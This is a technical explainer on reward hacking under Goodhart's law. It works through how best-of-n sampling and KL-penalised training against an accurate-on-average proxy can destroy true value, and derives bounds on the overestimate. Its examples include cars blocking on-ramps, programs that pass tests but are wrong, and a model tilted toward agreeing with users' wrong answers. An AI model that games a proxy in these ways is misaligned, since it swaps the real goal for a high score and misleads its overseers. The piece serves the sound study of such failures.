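# How optimising a proxy reward that is close on average can still cause a large loss on the true objective

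## What does it mean for a proxy to be close on average?

A proxy reward is a score that stands in for a goal that is hard to measure. Even if the score agrees with the goal on almost everything a system normally does, optimising it can still lead to bad results on the goal, because optimisation moves the system away from its normal behaviour and towards whatever scores highest. For example, higher average speed on ordinary roads goes with shorter journeys, so a planner might reasonably use average speed as the score. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) tried this in *Correlated Proxies*, using a simulator where a few self-driving cars regulate a stream of human drivers. The cars that learned to maximise average speed blocked the on-ramps, which kept the highway fast but left the traffic on the ramps at a standstill. Measured by total commute time, the real goal, the result was about 25 times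 worse than when the cars drove like people.

The general pattern is called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in a 1975 article on monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to collapse once they are used for control. The familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. Economists usually have in mind people who notice the target and change what they do, but a fixed score and a search for high scores are enough to produce the effect. Recent formal versions assume only the score and the search. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) treats the law as a claim about the correlation between proxy and goal, and examines when that correlation breaks down as optimisation gets stronger. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) adds a "Goldilocks' law", under which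 an imperfect proxy can still improve on present performance if the optimiser's capabilities are limited enough.

### Objectives, proxies and policies

Write y for an output: an answer to a question, say, or a manoeuvre on the road. The *true objective* r*(y) is the reward that the designer really wants to be high. The *proxy reward* r̂(y) is the score that the system optimises in its place. The *error* is the difference between them,

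e(y) = r̂(y) − r*(y),

and it is positive where the proxy overrates an output. (Some authors subtract the other way round, so signs need care when comparing papers.)

A *policy* assigns a probability to each output. The *reference policy* π_ref is the system's policy before optimisation, and the *optimised policy* π_opt is its policy afterwards. E_ref and E_opt denote averages over outputs drawn from π_ref and π_opt. The true value of a policy, V(π), is its average true reward, and its proxy value, V̂(π), is its average proxy reward. A language model has a different distribution over outputs for each prompt, so these definitions apply to each prompt separately.

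Designers use proxies because evaluating r* on every output is too expensive. OpenAI gives the example of judging how helpful or factually accurate a response is, which requires a person to check it carefully. Some proxies are hand-written formulas, like average speed. In another of Laidlaw and colleagues' simulators, the true reward captures a diabetic patient's health, while the proxy prioritises saving money on insulin. For language models, most proxies are learned or automated, and Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) survey the main kinds in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. A *reward model* learns from people's choices between pairs of responses and gives each response a number; the further apart two numbers are, the more confidently the model predicts which response people will prefer. An AI judge is another language model that evaluates responses in place of people. A programmatic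 checker runs unit tests or checks the final answer to a maths problem, and does not consider how the system got there. *How to post-train on a surrogate*, by Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), uses a medical example in which a physician's review of a drafted clinical note is the real standard and a language-model judge is the affordable substitute.

In a few tasks, the proxy and the true objective coincide. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) gives the example of proving a precisely stated theorem with a sound proof checker, where passing the check is the desired outcome.

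### Measures that pass for "close"

At least six different quantities can justify the claim that a proxy is close to the true objective, and they do not agree with one another. Take four outputs that the reference policy produces equally often, with true rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4, and four candidate proxies for them:

| Proxy rewards | Mean error | Mean absolute error | Mean squared error | Correlation | Pairs in the right order | Disagreement rate | True reward of the top-scored output |
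|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11, 12, 13, 14 | 10 | 10 | 100 | 1 | 6 of 6 | 100% | 4 |
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 2 | 5 | −1 | 0 of 6 | 100% | 1 |
| −20, 2, 3, 4 | −5.25 | 5.25 | 110.25 | 0.82 | 6 of 6 | 25% | 4 |
| 1, 2, 3.6, 3.5 | 0.03 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.94 | 5 of 6 | 50% | 3 |

The mean error is nearly useless by itself, because overrating and underrating cancel. If four outputs have true rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4, a proxy that scores them 4, 3, 2 and 1 has a mean error of zero but ranks them exactly backwards. The mean absolute error, ε = E_ref|e|, avoids this cancellation. From here on, "average error" means this quantity unless another measure is named.

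Theorists often prefer the mean squared error, E_ref[e²], which *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) uses. Squaring gives large mistakes more weight. An error of 100 on one output in 10,000, with no error on the rest, yields an average error of 0.01 but a mean squared error of 1. Because ε never exceeds the square root of the mean squared error, a small mean squared error guarantees a small ε, but not the other way round.

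Correlation ignores units. The scores 11 to 14 are each off by 10, but they still show perfectly which output is best. Laidlaw and colleagues define a proxy as a reward function that correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. They rejected the stricter requirement that errors stay below some fixed size everywhere, because in realistic cases they found proxies with arbitrarily large errors in certain states. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses the same definition.

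Accuracy on pairs, the share of pairs that the proxy puts in the right order, is a natural measure of a reward model because the model was trained on pairs. But it doesn't measure how much loss a wrong ordering causes. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) reports only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of the policy optimised against it.

The disagreement rate is even cruder, because it counts the outputs on which the proxy and the true objective differ by any amount. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a world with finitely many states. A score of −20 in place of 1 counts as one disagreement, and so would a score of 1.001. The −20 in the table does no damage, because no optimiser would pick that output. A score of +20 for the same output would give the same disagreement rate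 but would make the optimiser pick the worst output.

Each of these measures is an average under one particular distribution, and a proxy that is close under one distribution may not be close under another. Cross and colleagues weight all states of the world equally. Huang and colleagues weight outputs by how often the reference policy produces them, so an output it almost never produces has little effect on the average. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) shows that accuracy on pairs can depend heavily on where the pairs come from. Some reward models did well on pairs from UltraFeedback, a public collection of responses, but poorly on pairs from the model about to be trained. Those reward models were poor teachers and tended to cause reward hacking, which means gains in proxy reward at the expense of the true objective. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe the same problem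 in driving, where a car that imitates people slightly better on wide, empty roads can have a lower average loss and still respond much worse to rare hazards.

It is still natural to measure the error under the reference policy, because that is where training makes a learned proxy accurate. Huang and colleagues note that standard pipelines already fit r̂ to judgements of outputs that π_ref generated. This reduces the error on outputs that π_ref favours, but does not ensure that the error is small on others.

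### Three ways to fall short

"The proxy led to a bad result" can mean several things. The *overestimate* is the optimised policy's proxy value minus its true value, V̂(π_opt) − V(π_opt). The *true-objective gap*, which much of the literature calls regret, is the true value of the best available policy minus V(π_opt). *Harm* occurs when V(π_opt) is lower than V(π_ref), so not optimising would have been better.

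A large overestimate can be harmless. Suppose the reference policy produces outputs A and B equally often. A has a true reward and a proxy reward of 1. B has a true reward of 2 and a proxy reward of 10. The proxy overestimates B by 8 but correctly ranks it above A, so an optimiser picks B. The gap is zero, and the true value rises from 1.5 to 2.

Optimisation can also do harm when the proxy overestimates nothing. Suppose output A has a true reward and a proxy reward of 5, while output B has a true reward of 8 and a proxy reward of 4. The optimiser picks A because the proxy underrates B. The resulting true reward is 3 lower than B's and 1.5 lower than the reference policy's expected true reward of 6.5.

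The overestimate also has a practical drawback, because it makes sense only if the proxy and true reward share a scale. A reward model trained on comparisons has no natural zero, since adding 100 to every score changes none of its predictions about which response wins. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) therefore reports gains over the unoptimised system, in standard deviations. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) tracks the difference between the proxy reward and a "gold" reward that stands in for the true objective, and calls this difference "rent".

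Whether optimising a proxy has done harm depends on the baseline, and definitions of reward hacking have used different ones. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a proxy unhackable if switching from any policy to another that raises the proxy's expected value never lowers the expected true value. This condition is so strong that, over the set of all stochastic policies, two reward functions can satisfy it only if one of them is constant. Laidlaw and colleagues instead compare the optimised policy only with the reference policy. Under their definition, merely mediocre results do not count as reward hacking, and neither does optimising a score that was never related to the goal.

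### How optimisation changes the distribution

Closeness is averaged over the outputs of the reference policy π_ref, but the optimised policy π_opt produces outputs in different proportions. The *density ratio* w(y) = π_opt(y)/π_ref(y) is how many times as likely output y is under π_opt as under π_ref. Two summaries of this ratio are common. The *KL divergence* is the average of log w under π_opt, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. The *chi-squared divergence* is the average of w² under π_ref, minus one.

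Suppose a system gives an ordinary answer 99% of the time and an odd one 1% of the time, and optimisation brings the split to 50–50. The density ratio is 50 for the odd answer and about 0.505 for the ordinary one. The KL divergence is 0.5 × log 50 + 0.5 × log 0.505, or about 1.6 nats, and the chi-squared divergence is about 24. If the odd answer instead starts at 0.01% and the split again ends at 50–50, the KL divergence rises only to 3.9 nats, while the chi-squared divergence rises to about 2,500. Chi-squared divergence therefore increases much more than KL divergence when optimisation makes a very rare output common. It also measures *coverage*, which is how well the reference policy gives probability to the outputs of another policy. The coverage coefficient that Huang and colleagues use is the chi-squared divergence plus one.

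*Best-of-n sampling* is the simplest way to optimise a proxy. It draws n outputs from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. To see how far this moves the distribution, let u be the share of the reference policy's outputs that score no higher than y. For a single draw u is uniform between 0 and 1. The best of n draws has u below t only if all n draws do, which has probability tⁿ, so its density is n·uⁿ⁻¹. This density is also the density ratio, and it never exceeds n. Averaging its logarithm gives

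KL = log n + (n − 1) × (average of log u) = log n − (n − 1)/n,

since log u averages −1/n for the best of n draws.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that this formula is in general only an upper bound, though many papers have quoted it as exact. Its derivation assumes that no single output has appreciable probability. In their counterexample, the outputs are the two sides of a fair coin and the reward favours heads. The KL divergence can never exceed log 2, about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. In the 99-to-1 example, if the proxy prefers the rarer answer, 69 draws bring that answer to a 50% share. The formula gives 3.2 nats, twice the actual 1.6. The approximation is good when the same output is unlikely to turn up twice among the n draws. Even then, the KL divergence grows slowly with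 n. OpenAI, which treats the formula as exact, puts the number of draws needed for 10 nats at around 60,000.

Training usually goes further, and its idealised form is the *exponential tilt*:

π_opt(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(β r̂(y)) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one and β sets the strength of optimisation. At β = 0 nothing changes, and as β grows the policy concentrates on the outputs with the highest proxy reward. The tilt is the exact solution to a standard training problem, which is to maximise the average proxy reward minus 1/β times the KL divergence from π_ref. Substituting the formula shows why: for any policy π, that objective equals (log Z − KL(π‖π_opt))/β, and it is largest when π is π_opt itself. Dandapanthula and colleagues call it a simplifying assumption that real training ends up there. In the 99-to-1 example, with proxy rewards of 1 for the odd answer and 0 for the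 ordinary one, β = log 99, about 4.6, produces the same 50–50 split as the 69 draws.

The shortfalls can change substantially as optimisation proceeds. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives exact values for an example with five outputs. The reference policy has a true value of 0.3085, and the best output has a true value of 0.90. As n grows, best-of-n sampling first raises the true value to about 0.68, which leaves a gap of 0.22 from the best output and no harm. The true value then falls towards 0.10, the true reward of an output that the reference policy produced once in 200 draws. The proxy and its average error under π_ref stay the same as n grows.

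The density ratio accounts for the difference. The overestimate is the average error under the optimised policy, and one can write it as an average under the reference policy with w as a weight:

V̂(π_opt) − V(π_opt) = E_opt[e] = E_ref[w × e].

If the ordinary and the odd answer both have a true reward of 0, the proxy's average error under the reference policy is 0.01. After optimisation, the odd answer has fifty times as much weight in the average, so the proxy overestimates the true reward by 0.5 on average.

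## How can a proxy that is almost always right lead to a bad choice?

Suppose a language model answers a question, and 99.9% of the reference policy's responses are ordinary. Their true rewards are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the proxy scores each of them exactly right. The other 0.1% have a true reward of 0, but the proxy scores them 1.1 because it badly overrates something they contain.

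This proxy is excellent by the usual measures. Its average error is 0.001 × 1.1 = 0.0011, and its correlation with the true reward is about 0.993. It misorders a random pair of responses only when one is worthless and the other ordinary. This happens with probability 2 × 0.999 × 0.001 ≈ 0.002, so the proxy ranks about 99.8% of pairs correctly.

### What happens as n grows

Now let best-of-n sampling choose the response. If even one of the n draws is worthless, its score of 1.1 beats every ordinary response, and the choice has a true reward of 0. With probability 0.999ⁿ all the draws are ordinary. The proxy then picks the one that really is best, and the largest of n uniform draws averages n/(n + 1). The true value of best-of-n is therefore

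V(n) = 0.999ⁿ × n/(n + 1).

| Draws n | Chance that the choice is worthless | True value if all draws are ordinary | True value | Proxy value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.501 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.909 | 0.900 | 0.911 |
| 31 | 3.1% | 0.969 | 0.939 | 0.973 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.990 | 0.896 | 1.001 |
| 693 | 50.0% | 0.999 | 0.499 | 1.049 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 0.999 | 0.367 | 1.063 |
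| 5,000 | 99.3% | 1.000 | 0.007 | 1.099 |

The first few draws help a great deal, because one more ordinary response often beats the best so far. Going from n draws to n + 1 changes the true value by

0.999ⁿ × [1/((n + 1)(n + 2)) − 0.001 × (n + 1)/(n + 2)].

The first term in the brackets is the expected improvement in the best ordinary response. The second is the expected loss, which is the 0.1% chance that the new draw is worthless multiplied by the value that would be lost. For the eleventh draw, the improvement is 0.0076 and the expected loss is 0.0009. The improvement shrinks roughly as 1/n², while the expected loss stays close to 0.001. At the thirty-second draw the expected loss is slightly larger than the improvement, so the true value peaks at n = 31.

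Between 31 and about 690 draws, each extra draw lowers the true value on average, though the result is still better than a single unselected response. From 693 draws, the average true value is below its starting point, which is harm in the sense defined earlier. At 1,000 draws, the system returns a nearly perfect response 37% of the time and a worthless one the rest of the time, so the average does not describe a typical response. By 5,000 draws, the pool almost certainly contains a worthless response, and the system selects one whenever it is present.

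The proxy value rises throughout, so someone watching only that column would see steady progress. But the density ratio of the worthless responses also rises, from 1 at the start to about 31 when the true value peaks and 632 at 1,000 draws. At 1,000 draws, the overestimate is 632 × 0.0011, or about 0.70.

This procedure is not designed to find the flaw. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an encyclopedia-style entry on AI alignment, compares this to the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bid tends to come from someone who has overestimated the item, even if the bidders are right on average. The entry also argues that a wider search uncovers smaller flaws, and in this example we can calculate how much smaller. If a share p of the responses is worthless, the peak comes at about 1/√p draws and harm begins at about 0.69/p. If worthless responses are a hundred times rarer, at one in 100,000,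 the peak rises to 0.994 and comes at 316 draws. Harm then starts at around 69,000 draws, and the limit as draws increase is still zero.

### The same calculation for any proxy

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, work with a formula that covers this example and many others. It takes Q(u), the average true reward of responses at rank u in the proxy's ordering, and weights it by the best-of-n density derived earlier:

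V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) × n uⁿ⁻¹ du.

In the worked example, Q(u) rises linearly from 0 to 1, then drops to 0 at u = 0.999. The density shifts quickly towards the top as n grows. At n = 64, about half of it lies above the 99th percentile, a region that has only 1% of the weight in an ordinary average.

Gui and colleagues also prove that, with n draws and true rewards between 0 and 1, a flaw confined to the top share δ of responses can change the true value by at most about nδ. Such a flaw therefore has little effect until n approaches 1/δ, which is 1,000 here. The true reward peaks much sooner because even a small loss can cancel the remaining gains. At 31 draws the flaw lowers the true reward by only 0.03, but even a perfect proxy would have only 0.03 left to gain.

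Rise and fall is one of four possible patterns that Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) list in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*: steady improvement, improvement followed by decline, decline followed by improvement, and immediate decline. Their theorem allows at most one turning point for any bounded true reward, which is too strong. If the worked example also includes one response in a million that is worth 1 and scores 2, the true value has two turning points. It rises to 0.94, falls to about 0.01 after several thousand draws, and climbs past 0.99 by five million, once the excellent response is usually in the pool. Gui and colleagues prove a safer version, in which V(n) can have no more turning points than Q(u).

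Khalaf and colleagues also built a flaw of this kind into a set of real responses. They generated 60,000 answers to a single summarisation prompt and made the proxy equal to the true reward except in the top few per cent of scores, where a higher proxy reward meant a lower true one. Under best-of-n, the true reward rose and then fell as the number of draws grew. With the flaw in only the top 5%, a less greedy selection rule, tuned with access to the true reward, did about 10% better than best-of-n from roughly 50 draws onwards. This confirms the arithmetic on a real distribution of responses, but because the experimenters planted the flaw, it doesn't show how often learned proxies have such flaws. In the candidate pools that Gui and colleagues examined, failures in the tail were rare.

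### Training instead of sampling

Under the exponential tilt, the idealised form of training, the true value also rises and then falls. In the worked example it peaks at about 0.88 near β = 12 and drops below its starting value at about β = 33.

One difference is that the size of the proxy's mistake now matters, because the tilt depends on the scores themselves and not only on their order. Dandapanthula and colleagues analyse a simpler case with a single grade of good output and a set of rare bad ones. The bad outputs have total probability ε, and the proxy scores them higher than the good output by a margin γ. Under the tilt, the odds of a bad output against a good one are

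ε × exp(βγ) / (1 − ε),

which reach one to one at β = log((1 − ε)/ε)/γ. With ε = 0.001, a margin of 1 requires a β of about 7, and a margin of 0.1 requires about 69. A small margin delays the switch to bad outputs, but for any positive margin a large enough β brings it about.

The tilt was also calculated for a real language model, Qwen3.8-27B, on trivia questions where the user had already said they believed a wrong answer. The model could give either the correct answer or the user's, and before the tilt it was wrong 3.1% of the time. The proxy was a second copy of the model, prompted to reward agreement with the user. At β = 4, the tilt raised the error rate to 37.7%.

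### Changing one feature at a time

True reward falls in the worked example only because the proxy's errors have four properties. They make scores too high, they are large enough to rank bad responses above good ones, they occur on responses the optimiser can reach, and those responses cause a large loss on the true objective. Changing any one of these properties removes the problem, often without changing the average error.

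| Change to the example | Average error | True value at n = 31 | At n = 1,000 | At n = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0011 | 0.939 | 0.367 | 0.007 |
| Worthless responses score −1.1 | 0.0011 | 0.969 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Worthless responses score 0.5 | 0.0005 | 0.969 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Every response has an error of at most 0.0011 | At most 0.0011 | At least 0.966 | At least 0.996 | At least 0.997 |
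| Worthless responses never occur | 0 | 0.969 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| The rare responses are worth 1 and score 2.1 | 0.0011 | 0.970 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The direction of the proxy's error matters. Scoring a worthless response −1.1 is as inaccurate as scoring it 1.1, but best-of-n then picks it only if every draw is worthless. More generally, a proxy that never overrates a response can do very little harm, because the optimised policy's true value is at least its proxy value. Optimisation does not lower the proxy value, which started only 0.0011 below the reference policy's true value, so the true value can fall by at most 0.0011. The true-objective gap can still be large, since the proxy may underrate a rare response that is far better than the rest.

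Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so an error's effect depends on whether it lifts a response past the good ones. If the proxy gave worthless responses a score of 0.5, it would still overrate them by half the length of the scale, but they would win only when every ordinary draw scored below 0.5. With ten draws, the chance that the pool contains a worthless response and every ordinary draw scores below 0.5 is about 1 in 50,000. Scores of 1.001, 1.1 and 1,000 would all do exactly the same damage, although the average error would be about 0.001 with a score of 1.001 and about 1 with a score of 1,000.

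Bad responses that only tie with good ones on the proxy are enough to limit the gains from optimisation. Suppose 20% of a coding model's programs are correct, and another 1% are wrong but pass the unit tests. If the system keeps sampling until a program passes, the result is correct 20 times out of 21, however many attempts it makes. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied this ceiling on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of programming problems whose tests have limited coverage. They found that a model's false positive rate was strongly correlated with its accuracy on a single attempt, and conclude that no amount of resampling lets a weak model match a sufficiently strong one. When a wrong program that passes is treated as worse than no program, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

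**Concentration.** The worked example packs all the error into one response in a thousand. Spread it out so that no response is off by more than 0.0011, and the proxy can prefer a worse response only if the two differ by at most 0.0022: one overrated by 0.0011 and the other underrated by the same amount. The loss can never exceed that difference, whatever n is. (Random noise spread over all outputs, with no limit on its size, behaves differently and depends on the shape of its distribution.)

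Best-of-n can return only what the reference policy produces. If the worthless responses have probability zero, the true value is n/(n + 1), and the proxy's scores for those responses have no effect. A restricted optimiser can give similar protection, but only if the proxy's flaw lies outside the optimiser's range. In the five-output example from *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, best-of-n ends near 0.10, while a family of policies that can adjust the probabilities only to a limited degree ends at 0.603. The same family ends at 0.042 with a different proxy, whose largest overestimate falls on an output that the reference policy already produces half the time.

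In the last row of the table, the rare responses have the same error as before, 1.1, and best-of-n picks them just as often, but choosing them is right because they now have a true reward of 1. This affects how to read the advice that a proxy must be accurate "at the top". *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares proxies that reverse the order of different parts of the reward scale, with true rewards again uniform between 0 and 1. The reversal leaves the distribution of scores unchanged, so a given amount of tilt has the same KL divergence for every proxy. Reversing the worst responses hardly matters, because they still score below everything else. When the proxy is wrong about the best responses, performance can look acceptable at a small KL divergence and then deteriorate as the divergence grows. A proxy that ranks only the top 10% correctly soon comes close to the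 optimum.

The size of the loss still depends on which responses the proxy misplaces. If it reverses the order of only the top 10% of responses, the highest score goes to a response worth 0.9, and even unlimited optimisation loses no more than 0.1. In the worked example, the misplaced responses come from the very bottom of the true scale, so enough optimisation can lose all the true value even though only one response in a thousand is misplaced.

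## How much loss can a given average error allow?

In the worked example, optimising a proxy with an average error of 0.0011 eventually lost all of the true value, while other proxies with the same average error caused no loss. A general limit on the loss has to hold for every proxy with a given average error. Its derivation starts by splitting the true-objective gap into two parts.

### Overrating the choice, underrating the alternative

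Let π_opt be the available policy with the highest proxy value, and π_best the one with the highest true value. A policy's true value is its proxy value minus its average error, so

V(π_best) − V(π_opt) = E_opt[e] − E_best[e] − (V̂(π_opt) − V̂(π_best)).

The bracket cannot be negative, because no available policy has a higher proxy value than π_opt. Dropping it leaves

gap ≤ E_opt[e] − E_best[e].

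E_opt[e] is the overestimate, or how much the proxy overrates what the optimiser chose. The second term, −E_best[e], is how much the proxy underrates what the optimiser missed. In the worked example with unlimited draws, the proxy overrates the worthless responses by 1.1 and scores the best response correctly, so the limit is 1.1. The actual gap is 1, which is 0.1 below the limit because the proxy scores a worthless response 0.1 higher than the best one. Underrating alone can also produce a gap. In the earlier example, outputs worth 5 and 8 scored 5 and 4, so the limit is 4 and the gap is 3.

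The comparison need not be with the very best policy. For any available policy π, the same algebra gives

gap ≤ [V(π_best) − V(π)] − E_π[e] + E_opt[e].

Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, prove a version of this for any decision made by maximising a proxy. They choose the π that makes the first two terms smallest, and replace the last term with the largest overestimate of any option. A single overrated bad policy can therefore be enough to cause a large loss, whereas a proxy could badly underrate 999 of 1,000 good policies without harm, provided it scored the remaining one accurately and overrated nothing.

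Their limit is exact in some cases. Suppose two options are worth 0 and 1, and the proxy scores both at 1. If the tie goes to the worthless option, the gap and the limit are both 1. (The printed proof sends the tie to the other option, which would make the gap 0.)

Putting π_ref in place of π_best gives a limit on harm:

V(π_ref) − V(π_opt) ≤ E_opt[e] − E_ref[e] ≤ E_opt[e] + ε.

Here the average error ε bounds the underrating, because it is measured under the reference policy. Only the overestimate still needs a bound. This version also covers imperfect optimisers, since it only requires the policy's proxy value to be at least as high as the reference policy's.

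### A limit on every error, and a limit on the average

If no available output has an error larger than δ in either direction, each of the two terms is at most δ, so the gap is at most 2δ however hard the system optimises. The gap can be as large as 2δ. With δ = 0.05, responses worth 0.60 and 0.70 can both score 0.65 on the proxy, and an optimiser that picks the worse one loses 0.10.

A small average error does not by itself limit the loss. If a proxy overestimates the true reward by ε/p on a set of outputs with probability p, and is exact everywhere else, its average error is ε whatever p is. But for a policy that produces only outputs in that set, the proxy overestimates the true reward by ε/p. With an average error of 0.001, the overestimate is 1 if the set has probability one in a thousand, and 1,000 if it has probability one in a million. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the loss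 cannot exceed 1, but that is the full range of the reward.

So a useful limit has to combine the average error with some measure of how far the policy has moved.

### Three limits on the overestimate

All three start from the identity E_opt[e] = E_ref[w × e], where w is the density ratio. They differ in how they separate w from e.

The *density-ratio bound* replaces w by its largest value, W:

E_opt[e] ≤ E_ref[w|e|] ≤ W × E_ref|e| = Wε.

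The *chi-squared bound* uses averages of squares. For any positive number c, the square of √c·w − |e|/√c cannot be negative, and expanding it gives

w|e| ≤ (c·w² + e²/c)/2.

Now average both sides under the reference policy. The right-hand side is smallest at c = √(E_ref[e²]/E_ref[w²]), where it becomes

E_opt[e] ≤ √(E_ref[w²] × E_ref[e²]) = √((1 + χ²) × E_ref[e²]).

This is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, with E_ref[w²] written as 1 + χ².

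The *KL bound* takes slightly more work. Choose any t above 0. The KL divergence is E_opt[log w], so

t × E_opt[e] − KL = E_opt[log(exp(te)/w)] ≤ log E_opt[exp(te)/w] ≤ log E_ref[exp(te)].

The first inequality holds because the average of a logarithm never exceeds the logarithm of the average. The second holds because dividing by w turns an average under π_opt back into one under π_ref, apart from outputs that π_opt never produces, and those can only add to the total. Rearranging,

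E_opt[e] ≤ (KL + log E_ref[exp(te)])/t,

and one is free to use whichever t gives the smallest result. If the average of exp(te) is infinite for every t, as it is when overrating is heavy-tailed, this limit is infinite too.

### How tight the limits are

Suppose the proxy reward is 1 too high on a set of outputs with total probability 0.001 under the reference policy, and correct on all other outputs. The average error and the mean squared error are then both 0.001.

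If optimisation moves the policy entirely onto this set, the density ratio there is 1,000 and its average square under π_ref is also 1,000. The density-ratio bound is then 1,000 × 0.001 = 1, and the chi-squared bound is √(1,000 × 0.001) = 1. The KL divergence is log 1,000, or 6.9 nats. The KL bound is 1.004 at t = 10 and approaches 1 as t increases. The actual overestimate is 1, which is 1,000 times the original average error.

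Smaller moves are more surprising:

| KL divergence (nats) | Overestimate | Density ratio on the overrated set | Chi-squared bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.008 | 8 | 0.032 |
| 0.1 | 0.037 | 37 | 0.048 |
| 1 | 0.221 | 221 | 0.223 |
| 3 | 0.534 | 534 | 0.534 |
| 6.9 | 1 | 1,000 | 1 |

A KL divergence of one nat is enough to give the overrated set a probability of 0.22. In every row the density-ratio bound equals the overestimate, and so does the KL bound with the best choice of t (in the last row, in the limit of large t). The chi-squared bound is loose for small moves. With no movement, it gives √0.001, about 0.032, when the true overestimate is 0.001.

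The KL bound is exact in this example and, more generally, whenever the policy is the reference policy tilted by exp(te), that is, whenever the error itself was in effect the optimisation target.

Among proxies whose errors are at most 1 in size and average 0.001, none allows a larger overestimate than this example at the same KL divergence. The exponential curve lies below the line joining its values at 0 and 1, so exp(te) ≤ 1 + |e|(exp(t) − 1). The average of exp(te) is therefore at most 1 + 0.001 × (exp(t) − 1), which is exactly its value for the all-or-nothing set. Spreading the errors more evenly therefore cannot raise the KL bound on the overestimate.

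One can now say how much a more accurate proxy helps. The next table gives the largest possible overestimate when errors are at most 1 in size:

| Limit on the policy | Average error 0.01 | Average error 0.001 | Average error 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density ratio at most 10 | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.00001 |
| Chi-squared divergence at most 9 | 0.31 | 0.096 | 0.003 |
| KL divergence at most 1 nat | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.095 |

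From the first column to the last, the proxy's average error falls 10,000-fold. The largest possible overestimate also falls 10,000-fold with a cap on the density ratio, but only about 100-fold with a cap on the chi-squared divergence and less than fourfold with a cap on the KL divergence. For very small ε, the largest overestimate under a KL cap shrinks only about as fast as KL/log(1/ε). Making the proxy more accurate on average therefore does little to limit the overestimate if the policy is constrained only by a KL cap.

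Capping the density ratio w at W also caps the other two quantities. The average of w² under π_ref equals the average of w under π_opt, so it cannot exceed W. The logarithm of that average is at least the KL divergence, so capping the average also caps the KL divergence. But a policy with a small KL divergence can still have a very large density ratio on some outputs.

Best-of-n sampling has a density ratio of at most n, so its overestimate is at most nε. Best-of-7 has a KL divergence of up to 1.1 nats, but it can raise an average error of 0.001 to no more than 0.007. Another policy with the same KL divergence could raise it above 0.22. For best-of-n, the average of w² is also at most n²/(2n − 1), or roughly n/2, which gives a second limit, the chi-squared bound. In the worked example at 31 draws, the density-ratio bound is 0.034, almost exactly the real overestimate, and the chi-squared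 bound is 0.14. At 1,000 draws, the chi-squared bound is tighter, at 0.78 compared with 1.1 for the density-ratio bound, and the real overestimate is 0.70.

For the exponential tilt, the density ratio is at most exp(β × the range of the proxy). If proxy rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β is 4, no output becomes more than 55 times as likely as it was before the tilt.

### From the overestimate to the gap

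The gap also depends on how much the proxy underrates π_best. The same three limits apply to this term, with π_best in place of π_opt and the sign of the error reversed. If every available policy has a density ratio of at most W, both terms are at most Wε, so the gap is at most 2Wε, which is the 2δ guarantee with Wε in place of the uniform error.

Without such a cap, a separate problem arises when the reference policy rarely produces the outputs of a good policy. Suppose the best policy always gives one particular output, and the reference policy produces it once in a million draws. The largest density ratio and the average squared ratio are then both a million, since the two are equal for a policy that always gives one output, as *Q\* Approximation Schemes for Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes. A proxy can have a tiny average error and still give this output almost any score.

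No cleverer way of using the proxy avoids this. For example, two sets of outputs, A and B, might each have probability 0.001, while everything else is worth 0 and scores 0. The proxy gives 0.5 to both sets. In one case A is worth 1 and B is worth 0, and in the other it is the reverse. The scores are the same in both cases, so any selection rule based on them must give the good set a probability of at most a half in at least one case, and there it loses at least 0.5. The proxy's mean squared error is only 0.0005. A policy that always answers from the good set has an average squared density ratio of 1,000, so the chi-squared bound allows it a loss of √(1,000 × 0.0005), or about 0.71, and the unavoidable loss of 0.5 is most of that.

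Huang and colleagues prove this in general. For any method that samples from the reference policy and consults the proxy, and for any coverage coefficient C from 16 up to the largest that the outputs permit, some true reward and some proxy with the stated mean squared error make the method fall short of a policy with coverage C or better by at least

¼ × √(C × mean squared error).

The chi-squared bound is therefore of the right order, and improving it requires knowing more about the error than its average square.

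Training with a KL penalty has a limit of a different form. Dandapanthula and colleagues count the penalty as part of the objective, so a policy's worth is its true value minus KL/β. By the identity given earlier for the exponential tilt, the loss from tilting by the proxy is then 1/β times the KL divergence from the proxy's tilt to the tilt by the true reward. One can walk from one tilt to the other by mixing the two rewards in changing proportions. Along that path, the second derivative of log Z is β² times the variance of the error, so the divergence between the endpoints is at most β²/2 times the largest variance met on the way. That variance, finally, is at most the largest density ratio on the path, W_path, times the variance under the reference policy. Altogether,

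loss ≤ (β/2) × W_path × Var_ref(e).

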